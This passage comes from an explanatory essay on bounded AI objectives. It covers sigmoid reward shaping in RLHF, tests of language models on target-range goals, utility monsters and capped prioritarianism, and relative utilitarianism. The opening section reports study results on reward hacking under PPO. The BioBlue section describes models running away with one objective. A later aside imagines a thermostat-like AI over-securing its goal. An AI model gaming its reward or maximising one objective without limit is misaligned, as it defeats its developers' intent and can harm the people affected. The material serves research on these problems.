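Here r_ref is the score of an answer to the same question from the model as it was before this stage of training. If both answers score the same, the reward is 0.5. A lead of 1 gives 0.73, a lead of 5 gives 0.993, and a lead of 10 gives 0.99995. The reward therefore rises quickly at first, but increasing the lead from 5 to 10 adds less than 0.007. The reward can also be read as the reward model's estimate of the chance that people would prefer the new answer.

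There are two reasons for this shape. The first is that very large rewards make training erratic for the critic, a second network that predicts how much reward an answer will earn, because it learns by minimising its squared errors. The training program uses the critic's predictions to decide which behaviour did better than expected, so bad predictions cause large, misguided changes to the language model. The second is that the reward model's highest scores are the least trustworthy. Fu and colleagues found that once the reward model's implied chance of preferring an answer passed about 0.8, that chance no longer matched how often an independent judge preferred the answer. A lead of about 1.4 is enough to reach that level, after which the language model can gain at most 0.2 more reward.

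They first trained Gemma2-2B, an open model with about two billion parameters, on roughly 33,000 examples with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They compared several ways of changing the reward. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, judged the results on two public tests. One test gives the win rate in the table, which is the share of answers that the judge preferred to those of the model before reinforcement learning, adjusted for length. The other, MT-Bench, scores conversations from 0 to 10.

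| Reward used in training | Win rate | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 50.0% | 4.6 |
| Unchanged score | 0.1% | 1.9 |
| Clipped to within one standard deviation of the running average | 0.0% | 1.3 |
| Logarithm of a sigmoid | 47.6% | 4.8 |
| Score from an average of five reward models | 60.7% | 4.7 |
| Rescaled between the lowest and highest scores so far | 67.0% | 4.9 |
| Sigmoid of the lead | 70.8% | 5.1 |

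Training on the unchanged score ruined the model. Clipping to a moving range did no better, probably because the range rises with the average score as the model learns to score higher, so the reward has no fixed limit. The logarithm of a sigmoid, which has a ceiling of 0 but no floor, did not prevent the decline either. Fu and colleagues also tried a fixed hard cap, min(r, 5), and found that lower ceilings reduced reward hacking. During a second pass through the training data, win rates fell for the rescaled score and the averaged reward models but stayed high for the sigmoid.

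The sigmoid preserves the reward model's ranking of answers, as any increasing function does, so it doesn't correct the reward model's mistakes. If the top-rated answer is nonsense, a perfect optimiser would still find it. The sigmoid only reduces the reward for going further in that direction. This fits the finding that it did little to improve the best model reached during training. Its main benefit was to keep the model good for longer, which gave developers more time to stop training.

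The results also depend on the model and the training algorithm. In further PPO experiments, Gemma2-9B's win rate fell to zero with unshaped rewards, while the model stayed stable with the sigmoid. Llama3.1-8B also collapsed without the sigmoid, but its win rate stayed above 60% with it. Qwen3-4B-Base did not collapse with either reward. When trained with another algorithm, GRPO, it won slightly more comparisons without the sigmoid (84%) than with it (81%).

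Fu and colleagues think the sigmoid helps GRPO less because GRPO has no critic. Another possible reason is that GRPO rescales the rewards. It generates several answers to each question, subtracts their average reward, and divides by the standard deviation. If a group contains two answers with leads of 5 and 10, the sigmoid reduces the difference between their rewards from 5 to less than 0.007. Dividing by the standard deviation then enlarges the difference to almost what it would have been without the sigmoid, so with only two answers the sigmoid has practically no effect. In larger groups, such as the groups of five used in these experiments, the sigmoid still changes the relative gaps between rewards but does little to limit their overall size.

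The largest of these models has nine billion parameters, and all the training data consisted of conversations. The results are good evidence that bounded rewards can stabilise PPO in small models, but weaker evidence about the frontier models of 2026. Fu and colleagues leave reasoning tasks to future work.

### Objectives with target ranges

A saturating reward never falls as the amount of something increases, but for many biological needs, such as food and heat, too much is as harmful as too little. Roland Pihlakas, an independent researcher, argues that AI objectives should imitate homeostasis, the process by which organisms keep their internal conditions within a healthy range. For things people can always use more of, such as money, he recommends diminishing returns.

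Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, tested whether language models can follow such objectives. They ran Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini ten times each in four simple simulations, with 100 steps per run. At every step the model saw the rules, the whole history and its latest rewards, and answered with one or two numbers. The researchers didn't train the models on these rewards, so the tests show how models act when told about a limited objective, not how training on capped rewards would change them.

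In the first simulation, each model had to keep one quantity near a target while random changes pushed it up and down. Each unit the model consumed raised the quantity and earned 1 point. If the quantity was more than 10 units from the target, the model lost 10 points for each unit of distance. Both models mostly kept the quantity near the target.

Both models often failed when there were two independent quantities, each with a target of 100. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept both quantities close to their targets for about forty steps. It then kept adding to the second even though that quantity was already too high, and exceeded the target by 229 units by step 97. In another run, the model began increasing its consumption by 5 units at almost every step. By step 99 it was consuming 325 units at once, and the quantity was 10,984 above its target. It was earning 325 points per step for consumption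 and losing more than 100,000 for the excess.

Another simulation tested diminishing returns. At each step, the model could divide up to 10 units between two totals, which started at 110 and 120. The reward for each total was logarithmic, and the model lost points when the totals were unequal. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku shared the units fairly evenly at first, then put all 10 into the first total at every step from step 11 on. It finished with totals of 1,076 and 154. The last 10 units earned less than 1 point, while the penalty for inequality at that step was 460. Leaving the penalty aside, the model earned about 254 points over the whole run, while an equal split would have earned 337.

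Adding a hint that the model should balance the totals improved performance but did not prevent every failure. In *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta report that models usually didn't recover once they started to favour one objective, although some runs succeeded until the end.

In the remaining simulation, the model harvested a resource that grew back. Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to take too much. GPT-4o mini let the stock reach its maximum of 20 and then harvested 2, 3 and 4 units in rotation. By the simulation's formula, it could have taken 5 units at every step and the stock would still have returned to 20, so it gave up about 40% of the sustainable harvest.

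Pihlakas and Kuriakose interpret the failures as a drift towards maximising one thing without limit, but they also offer a simpler explanation, that the models were continuing patterns in their own earlier answers. A series such as 15, 20, 25, 30 is easy for a language model to extend, and the rotation of 2, 3 and 4 fits this explanation better than a drive to maximise does. They found the patterns by reading the logs and published selected runs without overall failure rates, so it is unclear how often each failure occurs. Both models date from 2024, several generations before the strongest models of late 2026, and the same prompts might not mislead a current system.

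They suggest that developers usually add different rewards linearly, which can make it best to pursue one and neglect the rest. They also suggest that training with curved or target-range rewards would make it best to balance them. The simulations don't test this suggestion, because neither model received such training.

A target range wouldn't stop an AI from pursuing certainty. Pihlakas and Kuriakose write that such an objective works against the idea of a utility monster because it leaves nothing to maximise without limit. That is true of the quantity being controlled, but the AI can always make it slightly more likely that the quantity stays in range. An AI that has to keep a room between 19 and 21 degrees could, for example, build spare power stations or keep people away from the windows.

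## Limiting how much one individual can count

The designer of an AI that serves many individuals has to decide how much each of them can count. Luca Stroppa's argument for a per-individual cap begins with a case that resembles Nozick's utility monster but is harder to explain away.

### The Monstrous Conclusion

The Monstrous Conclusion is the claim that for any population, there is a better one consisting of a single individual, whom Stroppa calls the Monster. The claim applies even to a population of a hundred billion people with excellent lives, who enjoy great pleasures, understand the world deeply, finish difficult projects, have close relationships and suffer no pain or cruelty.

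Nozick's monster takes resources from people who already exist, so one can object that it harms them greatly or that it leaves them far worse off than the monster. Neither objection applies to Stroppa's case, because the hundred billion people never exist in the Monster's world. Nobody loses anything, and a population of one can't be unequal. The Monster's world also has higher total and average welfare, and the Monster may know and achieve more than any human. If its world is still worse, it must be for some other reason.

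Most well-known theories about which populations are better imply the Monstrous Conclusion. Suppose each of a hundred billion people has 100 units of welfare, for a total of 10 trillion units.

| Theory | Why a lone Monster wins | Welfare it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Total: more welfare in total is better | One being's welfare can exceed everyone else's combined | More than 10 trillion |
| Average: higher average welfare is better | The Monster's own welfare is the average | More than 100 |
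| Critical level: each person counts for their welfare minus, say, 10 | Subtracting 10 from every life puts no limit on any of them | Just over 9 trillion |
| Person-affecting: what matters most is making particular people better or worse off | The Monster can be one of the original people, made far better off | More than 10 trillion, even if each missing person counts as losing a whole life |

The strictest person-affecting theories avoid this problem because they make populations with different members incomparable. But that means they don't rank a hundred billion flourishing people above a hundred billion different people who are miserable.

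Limiting the value of additional people reduces the welfare the Monster needs to outweigh a large population. Under the earlier formula, which multiplies average welfare by 1,000n/(n + 1,000), the hundred billion people score just under 100,000, and a Monster with 100,100 units of welfare scores higher.

A theory could avoid the conclusion by counting how many people have enough, so that two people with enough always outweigh one Monster. But like a hard cap, such a theory has a sharp threshold, and it gives someone just below the threshold absolute priority over someone just above it. The economist Marcus Pivato's theory instead ranks people from worst off to best off and lets the value of each person's welfare depend on their rank. To work out how much a newborn would add, an AI using Pivato's theory would need to know the welfare of everyone who has ever lived or ever will. Stroppa thinks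 this is enough reason to reject it.

### Imagining the Monster

In *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, Parfit repeats his reply to Nozick from *Reasons and Persons*, that nobody can imagine the utility monster's life. In a passage from the earlier book, quoted in Barta's *A Bestiary of Utility Monsters* (2021), he compares the gap between the monster's life and ours to the gap between ours and the lives of barely conscious creatures, such as Plato's "contented oysters". If we can't imagine the monster's life, our feeling that it couldn't be worth so much may not be good evidence.

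Stroppa answers that nobody can picture the enormous number of people in the Repugnant Conclusion either, yet Parfit took that conclusion very seriously. In both cases, we don't need to picture a particular quantity to understand the claim that no quantity would be enough. He also thinks it implausible that a theory about which populations are better should depend on what the laws of nature allow. Barta similarly argues that a merely possible monster can still test a theory, and adds that people may someday be able to build one.

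The Monster's life might even be quite ordinary, apart from its length. If a happy human year is worth 1 unit, a single life of more than 10 trillion happy years contains more total utility than the lives of the hundred billion people. This version is easier to imagine but seems less disturbing. The two worlds contain about the same number of equally happy years, and some people will think neither is much better than the other. Part of the horror of the original case may come from picturing a glutton, or from the word "Monster".

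### Digital minds with more to gain

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue that AI could turn the thought experiment into a practical problem. They assume that an AI with the right design could be conscious. They call a being that gets far more welfare from resources than any human a "super-beneficiary", because they find "utility monster" pejorative and potentially offensive.

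One way to build such a being is to run it fast. Processors complete cycles millions of times faster than human neurons fire, so a digital mind might think thousands or perhaps millions of times as fast as a person. At a million times human speed, it would experience a million years in each calendar year and could reach 10 trillion happy years in 10 million calendar years. If each of its years were also a thousand times as good as a happy human year, it could reach the equivalent in 10,000 calendar years.

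A digital mind's pleasures might also be more intense. An animal can lose all its chances of reproducing in a few moments, for example by staying in a fire, but no single meal or mating improves those chances by nearly as much. Natural selection would therefore have favored extreme pain more than extreme pleasure. An engineer wouldn't have to copy this imbalance, and could try to design pleasures as intense as the worst human suffering.

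Other routes depend on what welfare is. If welfare means getting what one wants, a designer could give a mind a wish that is very easy to satisfy, such as that at least fourteen stars exist. If it includes knowledge, friendship or achievement, a digital mind might have more of these than any human. The size of the mind may matter too. A given budget would produce the most welfare if spent on a few giant minds when welfare grows faster than the cost of building a larger mind, or on vast numbers of tiny minds when it grows more slowly.

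Shulman and Bostrom also list fast reproduction and a low cost of living. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Shulman and Bostrom confuse one individual outweighing humans with many individuals doing so together. The objection seems right, and it matters here because a per-individual cap limits how much a single fast, blissful or giant mind can count, but not how much a large number of inexpensive minds can count together.

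None of this shows that anyone will build a super-beneficiary, or that software can have welfare at all. But the argument only requires that it be possible to beat the human brain in one of these respects, and the brain evolved to help its owner reproduce, not to produce welfare efficiently.

Shulman and Bostrom propose a compromise that needs no cap, in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99% of resources and humans get 0.01%. Someone who wants the largest total would find this about 99.99% as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. Ordinary humans might find it more than 90% as good as keeping everything for themselves, since digital minds could create astronomical wealth. If they made the economy a million times larger, 0.01% of it would be a hundred times what humanity has today. But the compromise depends on that growth, because in the apple example 0.01% of the harvest is a hundredth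 of an apple for nine beings to share.

A designer who does use a cap must decide how to treat beings with greater moral status than humans, which Shulman and Bostrom call super-patients. Some philosophers would multiply such a being's interests by a larger number than a human's. If the AI does this before it applies the cap, the being still can't count for more than the cap. If it applies the cap first and then multiplies by a million, the being can count for up to a million times the cap.

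### A ceiling on welfare or on its importance

Some philosophers deny that Nozick's utility monster is possible, because they think there is a limit to how well any life can go. In *Negative Utility Monsters*, Chappell (2021) finds such a limit plausible. He can't conceive of a level of welfare so high that sacrificing everyone to the monster would maximise total welfare, and he expects that most people can't either. If so, their reluctance to make the sacrifice may reflect doubt that the monster could gain so much, in which case the reluctance wouldn't count against utilitarianism.

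The limit might come from the nature of pleasure. A pleasure that fills a mind's attention leaves no room for a stronger one, so it may seem to be the greatest possible. Shulman and Bostrom reply that a larger, "more conscious" mind could contain more of this pleasure.

The other remedy is to accept that the Monster's welfare can grow without limit, but to limit how much that welfare counts. This is harder to justify to the Monster. If its welfare had a ceiling, then once it reached that ceiling it would have nothing more to gain, and an AI that gave it nothing more would do it no wrong. If the limit is only on how much its welfare counts, the Monster could still gain enormously, and the AI would knowingly pass over those gains. Shulman and Bostrom warn that failing to respect the interests of digital minds could be a moral catastrophe. But an AI can apply this kind of limit without being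 certain of anything about the minds it will meet.

### Asymptotic Prioritarianism

Stroppa's proposal is a form of prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off the person who receives it. A prioritarian who adds up welfare ranks populations by

V = Σ g(wᵢ)

where wᵢ is the welfare of individual i, and g is a function that always rises but by smaller and smaller steps. This isn't enough to stop the Monster. If g is the square root, the hundred billion people with 100 units each add up to 10^12, and a Monster with more than 10^24 units beats them.

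In Asymptotic Prioritarianism, g approaches an upper limit c but never reaches it. Stroppa doesn't choose a curve, but one example is g(w) = 100w/(w + 100), where c = 100. Someone with 100 units then counts for 50, so two such people together count for 100, which is more than any Monster can count for.

Most people would probably want the Monster to lose to a hundred billion happy people, but may be less sure that it should lose to two. Designers decide how many good lives outweigh any possible single life when they choose the limit, c. With c at a million, 10,001 people with 100 units each outweigh every possible Monster.

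### The two costs

Stroppa identifies two unwelcome implications. The first, the Trade-off Condition, affects many kinds of prioritarianism. Choose any welfare level w, any benefit Δ for someone at that level, and any multiplier k, however large. There is then a higher level v such that giving Δ to the worse-off person is better than giving k times as much to someone at v. In symbols, for every k > 1, every Δ > 0 and every w, there is some v > w such that

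g(w + Δ) − g(w) > g(v + kΔ) − g(v)

For example, suppose g is the logarithm, so that every doubling of welfare adds the same amount. Ana has 10 units, and an AI can either give her 10 more or give 10,000 to Ben, who has 20,000. Ana's welfare would double and Ben's would rise by half, so the AI helps Ana, although Ben would gain a thousand times as much. Even if the AI could give someone else a million times as much as Ana, it would still help Ana if that person already had more than 10 million units.

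The second cost is the Absolute Priority Principle, which follows if g has an upper limit. Choose any welfare level w and any benefit Δ. There is then a higher level v such that giving Δ to the worse-off person is better than giving any amount at all to someone at v. In symbols, for every w and every Δ > 0, there is some v > w such that, for every m > 1,

g(w + Δ) − g(w) > g(v + mΔ) − g(v)

With the curve 100w/(w + 100), raising Ana from 10 units to 20 adds 7.58 to the score. If Ben has 1,300 units, he already contributes 92.86 to the score, and no improvement in his life could add as much as 7.15. The AI would therefore choose to help Ana, however much it could do for Ben. Even raising Ana's welfare from 10 units by a thousandth of a unit adds more to the score than any benefit to someone with 13 million units.

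The formulas differ only in when we choose the multiplier. In the Trade-off Condition, we choose it first and then find someone so well off that they lose out despite it. A still larger benefit to that person can change the outcome. Under the logarithm, for example, the AI would help Ben if it could give him more than 20,000 units. In the Absolute Priority Principle, we choose the person first, and no benefit to them is ever large enough to change the outcome.

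### Whether the cost is worth paying

Stroppa argues that prioritarians are already committed to a conclusion almost as troubling as the Absolute Priority Principle. If they care about the worse off, they should prefer giving 100 units to someone who has 10 over giving 101 units to someone who has 1,000, prefer giving 100 units to someone who has 1,000 over giving 101 to someone who has 100,000, and so on. If there is always a level high enough that a benefit 1.01 times as large matters less, we can repeat the step. A benefit to the first person is better than one 1.01 times as large to a second, better-off person, which is better than one 1.01² times as large to a third, who is better off still. After 695 steps the multiplier is above 1,000, and with enough steps it can pass any number, which gives the Trade-off Condition. Stroppa finds this condition troubling but accepts it.

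Some prioritarians could reject the first step. They might give a unit of welfare a weight of 2 when a person has none, with the weight falling towards 1 as the person's life improves, as in the function w + 100(1 − exp(−w/100)). This gives real priority to someone in poverty but almost none to someone with 1,000 units over someone with 100,000. That seems reasonable, since both have wonderful lives. Under this function, a benefit never outweighs one more than twice its size, so the view avoids the Trade-off Condition. But it implies the Monstrous Conclusion, because the function has no upper limit.

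Stroppa's other argument doesn't depend on what prioritarians already believe. Suppose the Monstrous Conclusion is false, so that there is some population that no Monster is better than. Now imagine the same people with lives so bad that some Monster would be better, and improve their lives in small steps until they reach that population. At some point, a small improvement must take them from a population that some Monster is better than to one that no Monster is better than. No increase in the Monster's welfare can make up for the difference that improvement makes.

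For example, suppose the limit is 100, and one person has 100 units while another has 99.9. Their combined value is about 99.975, so a Monster with 400,000 units is better. If the second person gains a tenth of a unit, no Monster is better, however happy it is. Any theory that rejects the Monstrous Conclusion must give some small benefit this kind of priority. Asymptotic Prioritarianism goes further than necessary by giving every benefit, at every level, priority over benefits to someone well off enough, but this avoids a threshold at which the priority suddenly begins.

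This is the stronger argument. Anyone who can't accept the Monstrous Conclusion has to accept something close to the Absolute Priority Principle, and can only choose where it applies. A higher limit pushes it towards more extreme beings, but more people are then needed to outweigh a Monster:

| Limit c | People with 100 units who outweigh every Monster | Welfare at which no gain outweighs raising Ana from 10 to 20 |
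|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 1,220 |
| 10,000 | 101 | About 10 million |
| 1,000,000 | 10,001 | About 100 billion |

If an ordinary person has about 100 units of welfare and the limit is a million, the AI treats everyone whose life resembles a human one almost as a plain sum would. It ignores gains only to beings with a billion times an ordinary person's welfare. Stroppa asks whether we need to know how much Scrooge McDuck would gain before we give a meal to a hungry child. With a high limit, a rich man's gains would still count, and only a being far beyond any human would be treated as Stroppa treats Scrooge. That tradeoff seems acceptable, although a super-beneficiary might reasonably disagree.

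The cap creates another problem when the AI adds up what each person counts for, because fewer poor lives are needed to outweigh good ones. With the limit at 100, a thousand people with 100 units of welfare each count for 50, giving a total score of 50,000. A population of 50,501 people with 1 unit each scores slightly more, with only about half the total welfare. A plain sum would require more than 100,000 such people. Stroppa calls this an especially bad form of the Repugnant Conclusion, and suggests combining the cap with a critical level so that lives barely worth living don't raise the score. Averaging the capped values wouldn't work, because a lone Monster would have the highest average.

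### Whether to limit suffering too

So far the cap has applied only to good lives. Chappell tests whether the same reasoning holds for bad ones by imagining a utility monster that begins in massive suffering. One version of the apple example included such a being, which was still at −10,000 units after it got every apple. Many people who would refuse to give the apples to a blissful monster might want this one to have them. If so, they object to Nozick's case because it sacrifices people for someone who is already doing well, not because one individual can outweigh many.

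That is a reason to cap happiness and leave suffering without a limit. An AI could use the curve 100w/(w + 100) for lives above zero and count every unit below zero in full, and the two parts would join smoothly. Above zero, a benefit would matter more the worse off someone is, while below zero it would matter equally at every level. But ten billion happy people could then add at most 10^12 to the score, so a single being with a welfare of −10^12 would be enough to cancel out all of them.

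Some philosophers would accept the stronger claim that some lives contain so much suffering that no number of happy lives could make up for them. According to the Global Priorities Institute's summary of Andreas Mogensen's paper *The weight of suffering*, this view follows from a few plausible premises. Mogensen also explores the view's disturbing implications and ways to reject the premises. An AI that adds up finite values can't follow this view exactly, since enough happy people will always outweigh any one sufferer, but it comes close if the population is fixed and happiness is capped.

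Leaving suffering without a limit also lets Pascal's mugger, who no longer gains anything by promising to make one person enormously happy, threaten instead to create one victim with a welfare of −10^99. If the AI thinks there is one chance in 10^15 that the threat is genuine, giving in has an expected value of 10^84 units.

A lower limit prevents this, but it also has bad results. Suppose an AI scores each individual's welfare, w, as 100w/(|w| + 100), which stays between −100 and 100. A victim with a welfare of −10,000 adds −99.01 to the total score, and a victim with −1,000,000 adds −99.99. Making the torment a hundred times worse therefore lowers the total by only 0.98. Giving 1 unit of welfare to someone who has none raises it by 0.99, so the AI would accept the extra torment to provide that unit.

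The limit also reverses the priority for the worse off. Raising a mild sufferer from −20 to −10 adds 7.58 to the score, while raising someone from −10,000 to −2,000 adds only 3.77. The AI would even prefer one person at −10,000 to two people at −100 each, because the two count for −50 each, or −100 in total, and one person always counts for less than that.

A better formula can't remove this conflict. If each equal step down in welfare lowers the score by at least as much as the step before, the score falls without limit as welfare falls. A designer who wants a lower bound on the score has to make further suffering count for less at some point, so that a benefit to the worst off counts for less than the same benefit to someone who suffers less.

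The lower limit doesn't have to be as close to zero as the upper one. If the evolutionary argument about fire and food is right, the worst human pains are stronger than the best human pleasures, which is a reason to set the lower limit much further away. Suppose it is −1,000,000, with the cap on happiness still at 100. Increasing a victim's torment from −10,000 to −1,000,000 then lowers the score by about 490,000 instead of 0.98, and a mugger's threat with a 10^−15 chance of being real is worth at most a billionth of a unit. One victim can still count for as much as about ten thousand extremely happy people. The AI would also rather let one person suffer without limit than let two people suffer a million units each, but this happens only at levels of suffering that humans may be unable to experience.

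Digital minds might be able to suffer that much. Shulman and Bostrom think misery outside the human range may be possible, and note that humanity can thrive without producing such lives. They recommend measures to prevent anyone from creating extreme suffering with few resources, even if humans are somewhat worse off as a result. If those measures worked, an AI would seldom meet a victim close to the lower limit, and the exact position of that limit would matter less.

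## Giving every person the same range of utility

A designer who caps every individual at 100 units still has to decide what counts as one unit for each person. One way is to rescale everyone's utility to run from 0 to 1, which sets both the unit and the cap. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard built an AI objective around a version of this idea, and economists study the general rule as relative utilitarianism.

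### Hibbard's scored futures

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard 2015, first released in 2014) divides the work between two AI systems. The first system only learns. It observes people's daily lives and their conversations with electronic assistants, and builds a statistical model of the world that includes a model of each person. Each assistant talks to only one person, so none learns enough about society to manipulate it.

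The second system acts. It uses the finished model to judge each possible future:

1. It shows a simulated version of each person an interactive picture of that future.
2. It asks the simulated person to score the future between 0 and 1. Parents or guardians answer for young children.
3. The simulated person might give several different answers, so the system averages them, weighted by their probabilities.
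4. It averages the scores of all the people.

If uᵢ is person i's score and n is the number of people, the result is

U = (1/n) Σ uᵢ

The simulated people have the values that people hold now. If they instead had the values people would hold in the future being judged, the AI could raise the score by altering people's brains so that they liked everything.

Hibbard concedes there is no rigorous basis for adding up different people's utility values. But an AI that couldn't combine them would have to serve one person, who would then be a dictator. He compares the fixed range to the principle of "one person, one vote", since nobody can add more than 1 or less than 0 to the sum. He also expects an average over many people to smooth out the inconsistencies in their individual answers.

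The average always lies between 0 and 1, so this objective is bounded as well as capped. The bound protects the AI from Pascal's mugger but also makes it timid when the average is already high.

### Helping those with low scores

Hibbard considers replacing the average with the lowest score, an idea he takes from the philosopher John Rawls, who held that inequalities should benefit the worst off. He rejects it partly because even the most progressive societies don't help only their least contented members. It also fails if one inconsolable person gives every future a 0, because the lowest score is then 0 whatever the AI does, and the AI has no reason to prefer any future to another. Counting people who die as 0 causes the same problem.

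His compromise is

U = (1/n) Σ f(uᵢ)

where f rises from one end of the range to the other, but by smaller and smaller steps. Raising a low score then improves the total more than raising a high score by the same amount. Hibbard compares this to progressive taxation. He doesn't choose a formula, but f(u) = u(3 − u)/2 is one that fits. The table applies it to three futures, each scored by three people.

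| Scores | Average | Average after applying f | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 and 0.1 | 0.700 | 0.715 | 0.10 |
| 0.65 each | 0.650 | 0.764 | 0.65 |
| 0.11 each | 0.110 | 0.159 | 0.11 |

The first future has the highest plain average, while the second scores highest under the compromise. An AI that maximised the lowest score would choose the third future over the first, making two people far worse off to raise the third person's score by 0.01.

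Like a saturating cap, the compromise can violate the ex ante Pareto principle, because the AI may turn down a gamble that is better for the only person affected.

### Equal capacity as a decision

In the apple example, the best outcome for each of the ten beings is to get all 100 apples, and the worst is to get none. If we rescale everyone's utility to run from 0 to 1, each apple is worth 0.01 to whoever gets it, including the monster, which loses its hundredfold advantage. The utilities now sum to 1 however the AI divides the apples, so a plain average gives it no reason to favour any division. With Hibbard's f, the AI gives each being ten apples.

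Rescaling doesn't show that the monster gains no more from an apple than anyone else. Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and relative utilitarianism*, acknowledge that the rule treats people as if they had equal capacities for well-being "even if they do not". They follow Lionel Robbins, who was sceptical about comparing utilities and wrote in 1938 that equal capacity was an ethical postulate, not a scientific finding.

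Börgers and Choo (2017) describe the decision in terms of chances. Suppose a planner can shift one percentage point of probability from Alice's least favourite outcome to her favourite, but doing so would shift one point from Bob's favourite outcome to his least favourite. Under relative utilitarianism, these changes exactly balance, whatever those outcomes are.

### Two routes to the same rule

Relative utilitarianism rescales each person's von Neumann–Morgenstern utility to run from 0 to 1, then adds up the results. No rule for combining individual rankings can satisfy all of Arrow's conditions, so *Relative Utilitarianism* (Dhillon and Mertens, 1999) weakens them and applies them to preferences over lotteries. The paper proves that relative utilitarianism is the only rule that satisfies all the weakened conditions.

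The main change Dhillon and Mertens make is to Arrow's condition that a comparison of two options must not depend on any others. Arrow's version also prevents the group ranking from depending on how strongly people prefer one option to the other, and Dhillon and Mertens drop that requirement. They quote Arrow's remark that anyone who wants to infer the strength of people's preferences from their choices has to look at other alternatives too.

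For example, if Alice prefers a concert, Bob prefers a film, and these are the only options, rescaling gives each person's favourite a 1 and the other option a 0, so the two options tie. Adding karaoke, which nobody wants, breaks the tie. Alice's original utilities are 10 for the concert and 0 for both the film and karaoke. Bob's are 0 for the concert, 3 for the film and −9 for karaoke. Bob's range is now 12 units wide, so his rescaled utilities are 0.75 for the concert and 1 for the film. Alice's are still 1 and 0, so the concert wins by 1.75 to 1.

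Karni and Weymark give a shorter argument. They keep the axioms of Harsanyi's theorem, which imply that the overall ranking is a weighted sum of individual utilities, and add an axiom of impartiality. Under this axiom, if Alice prefers one lottery, Bob prefers another just as strongly, and everyone else is indifferent, the two lotteries must rank equally.

They measure the strength of a preference by the difference in utility on the 0-to-1 scale. If Alice's and Bob's preferences both have a strength of 0.3, impartiality requires 0.3 times Alice's weight to equal 0.3 times Bob's weight, so their weights are the same. Repeating this for every pair of people gives everyone the same weight. (The theorem also assumes that for each person there are two lotteries between which only that person has a preference.)

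This proof is clear about its assumptions, but it won't persuade anyone who doubts that a common range is fair, because the axiom already uses the 0-to-1 scale. Karni and Weymark say that their choice of scale requires a normative judgement and their arguments for it are contentious.

### Equal range without equal influence

Amartya Sen objected in 1970 that other rules are just as symmetrical. For example, one could set each person's worst option at 0 and make that person's utilities add up to 1. Suppose there are ten options, and one person likes only one of them while another likes nine equally. A common range of 0 to 1 gives every liked option a 1, whereas Sen's alternative gives the first person's favourite a 1 and each of the second person's nine a ninth.

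In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, the philosophers Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord propose "equal say" as a test for choosing between such rules. They mostly discuss a person who is unsure which moral theory is true, but expect their arguments to also apply to combining people's preferences.

They imagine that Sophie could save her family by lying to a murderer at the door. She gives a 1% chance to a theory on which lying is absolutely wrong, and 99% to a form of utilitarianism whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. If both theories have the same range, lying is as bad on the first as a drop from the top of the scale to the bottom is on the second. Sophie should therefore tell the truth, even if she gives the first theory only a 0.000001% chance.

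The problem is just as serious when the views belong to different people. If the family has four members and each life saved counts as one happy life, saving them is worth 4 out of 20 billion units to each utilitarian. A single person who cares only about lying would outweigh almost five billion utilitarians. Everyone has the same range, but catastrophes and triumphs unrelated to this decision take up most of the utilitarians' range.

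Cotton-Barratt and colleagues propose equalising the variance of people's utilities instead. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and its square root is the standard deviation. For a given range, the standard deviation is larger for someone who sorts all outcomes into two equally common classes than for someone who finds nearly all outcomes similar, with rare extremes. Dividing each person's utilities by their standard deviation therefore gives the second person more weight in ordinary decisions.

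Their first argument starts from someone who is indifferent between all options and so has no influence on the decision. They measure each other person's say by how far that person's utilities are from complete indifference. With the ordinary geometric notion of distance, equal say means equal variance. But if distance means the gap in utility between a person's best and worst options, the same argument supports an equal range. Their second argument, based on how much each person would expect to gain from slightly more weight in the decision, supports equal variance. They conclude only tentatively that equalizing variance is best.

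*Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a post about joint work with the same three philosophers, concludes instead that a common range has the best formal properties. One advantage is that listing the same option several times doesn't change the result. Suppose Alice's utilities are 1 for a concert, 0.5 for a walk and 0 for a film, and Bob's are 1 for the film and 0 for the others. If we equalise variance and weight the three options equally, the concert beats the film by 2.45 to 2.12. If we then list the concert four times, once for each row of seats, the film wins by 2.68 to 2.62, even though neither of them cares where they sit. With a common range, the concert and the film tie on both lists.

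A designer could avoid this by giving the four concerts the weight of one, but the AI would then have to recognise every difference that nobody cares about. The post's examples include the colour of the ink in a proposal and the light from a distant star.

### One decision or all of them

A designer also has to choose which set of outcomes to rescale over. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call a method narrow if it rescales utilities separately for each decision, and broad if it uses one scale for all decisions.

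With only two options, a narrow common range amounts to a majority vote, since each person gives 1 to one option and 0 to the other. Majority votes can produce cycles. *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Baum 2020) illustrates this with three people who rank three options in the orders A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. A majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prove that every narrow method of this kind can produce such cycles.

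A narrow method also makes every decision equally important to everyone with a preference about it. Suppose a new road would save 51 people a minute's walk and keep 49 others awake at night. A narrow method would favor the road because more people benefit than lose. A broad method could count the minute's walk as a tiny part of a person's range and the lost sleep as a larger part. But a broad range includes the most extreme outcomes a person can conceive of, and these may greatly affect the scale.

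### The odd number of stars

Suppose Carol and Dan have the same everyday wishes, which together give each of them between 0 and 1 unit of utility. Carol also wants the number of stars in the galaxy to be odd, and gets another 99 units if it is. Her utility therefore ranges from 0 to 100, and Dan's from 0 to 1.

Rescaling to a common range makes Dan the utility monster, even though Carol is the one with the intense preference and he wants apples no more than she does. The rescaling divides all of Carol's numbers by 100 and leaves Dan's unchanged. Her everyday wishes are then worth at most 0.01, so Dan's count for a hundred times as much. If the utility that each gets from apples is proportional to the square root of the number of apples, an AI with 100 apples gives Dan about 99.99 and Carol about 0.01.

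Carol does gain influence if the AI can change the number of stars. An odd number is worth 0.99 to her after rescaling, almost as much as everything Dan wants is worth to him. That leaves little of her utility range for anything else she wants.

Equalising variance doesn't help if odd and even are equally likely, because the stars then account for nearly all of Carol's variance. It does help if her special wish is for something very improbable. The table compares the methods, assuming an everyday wish has a 50% chance of coming true.

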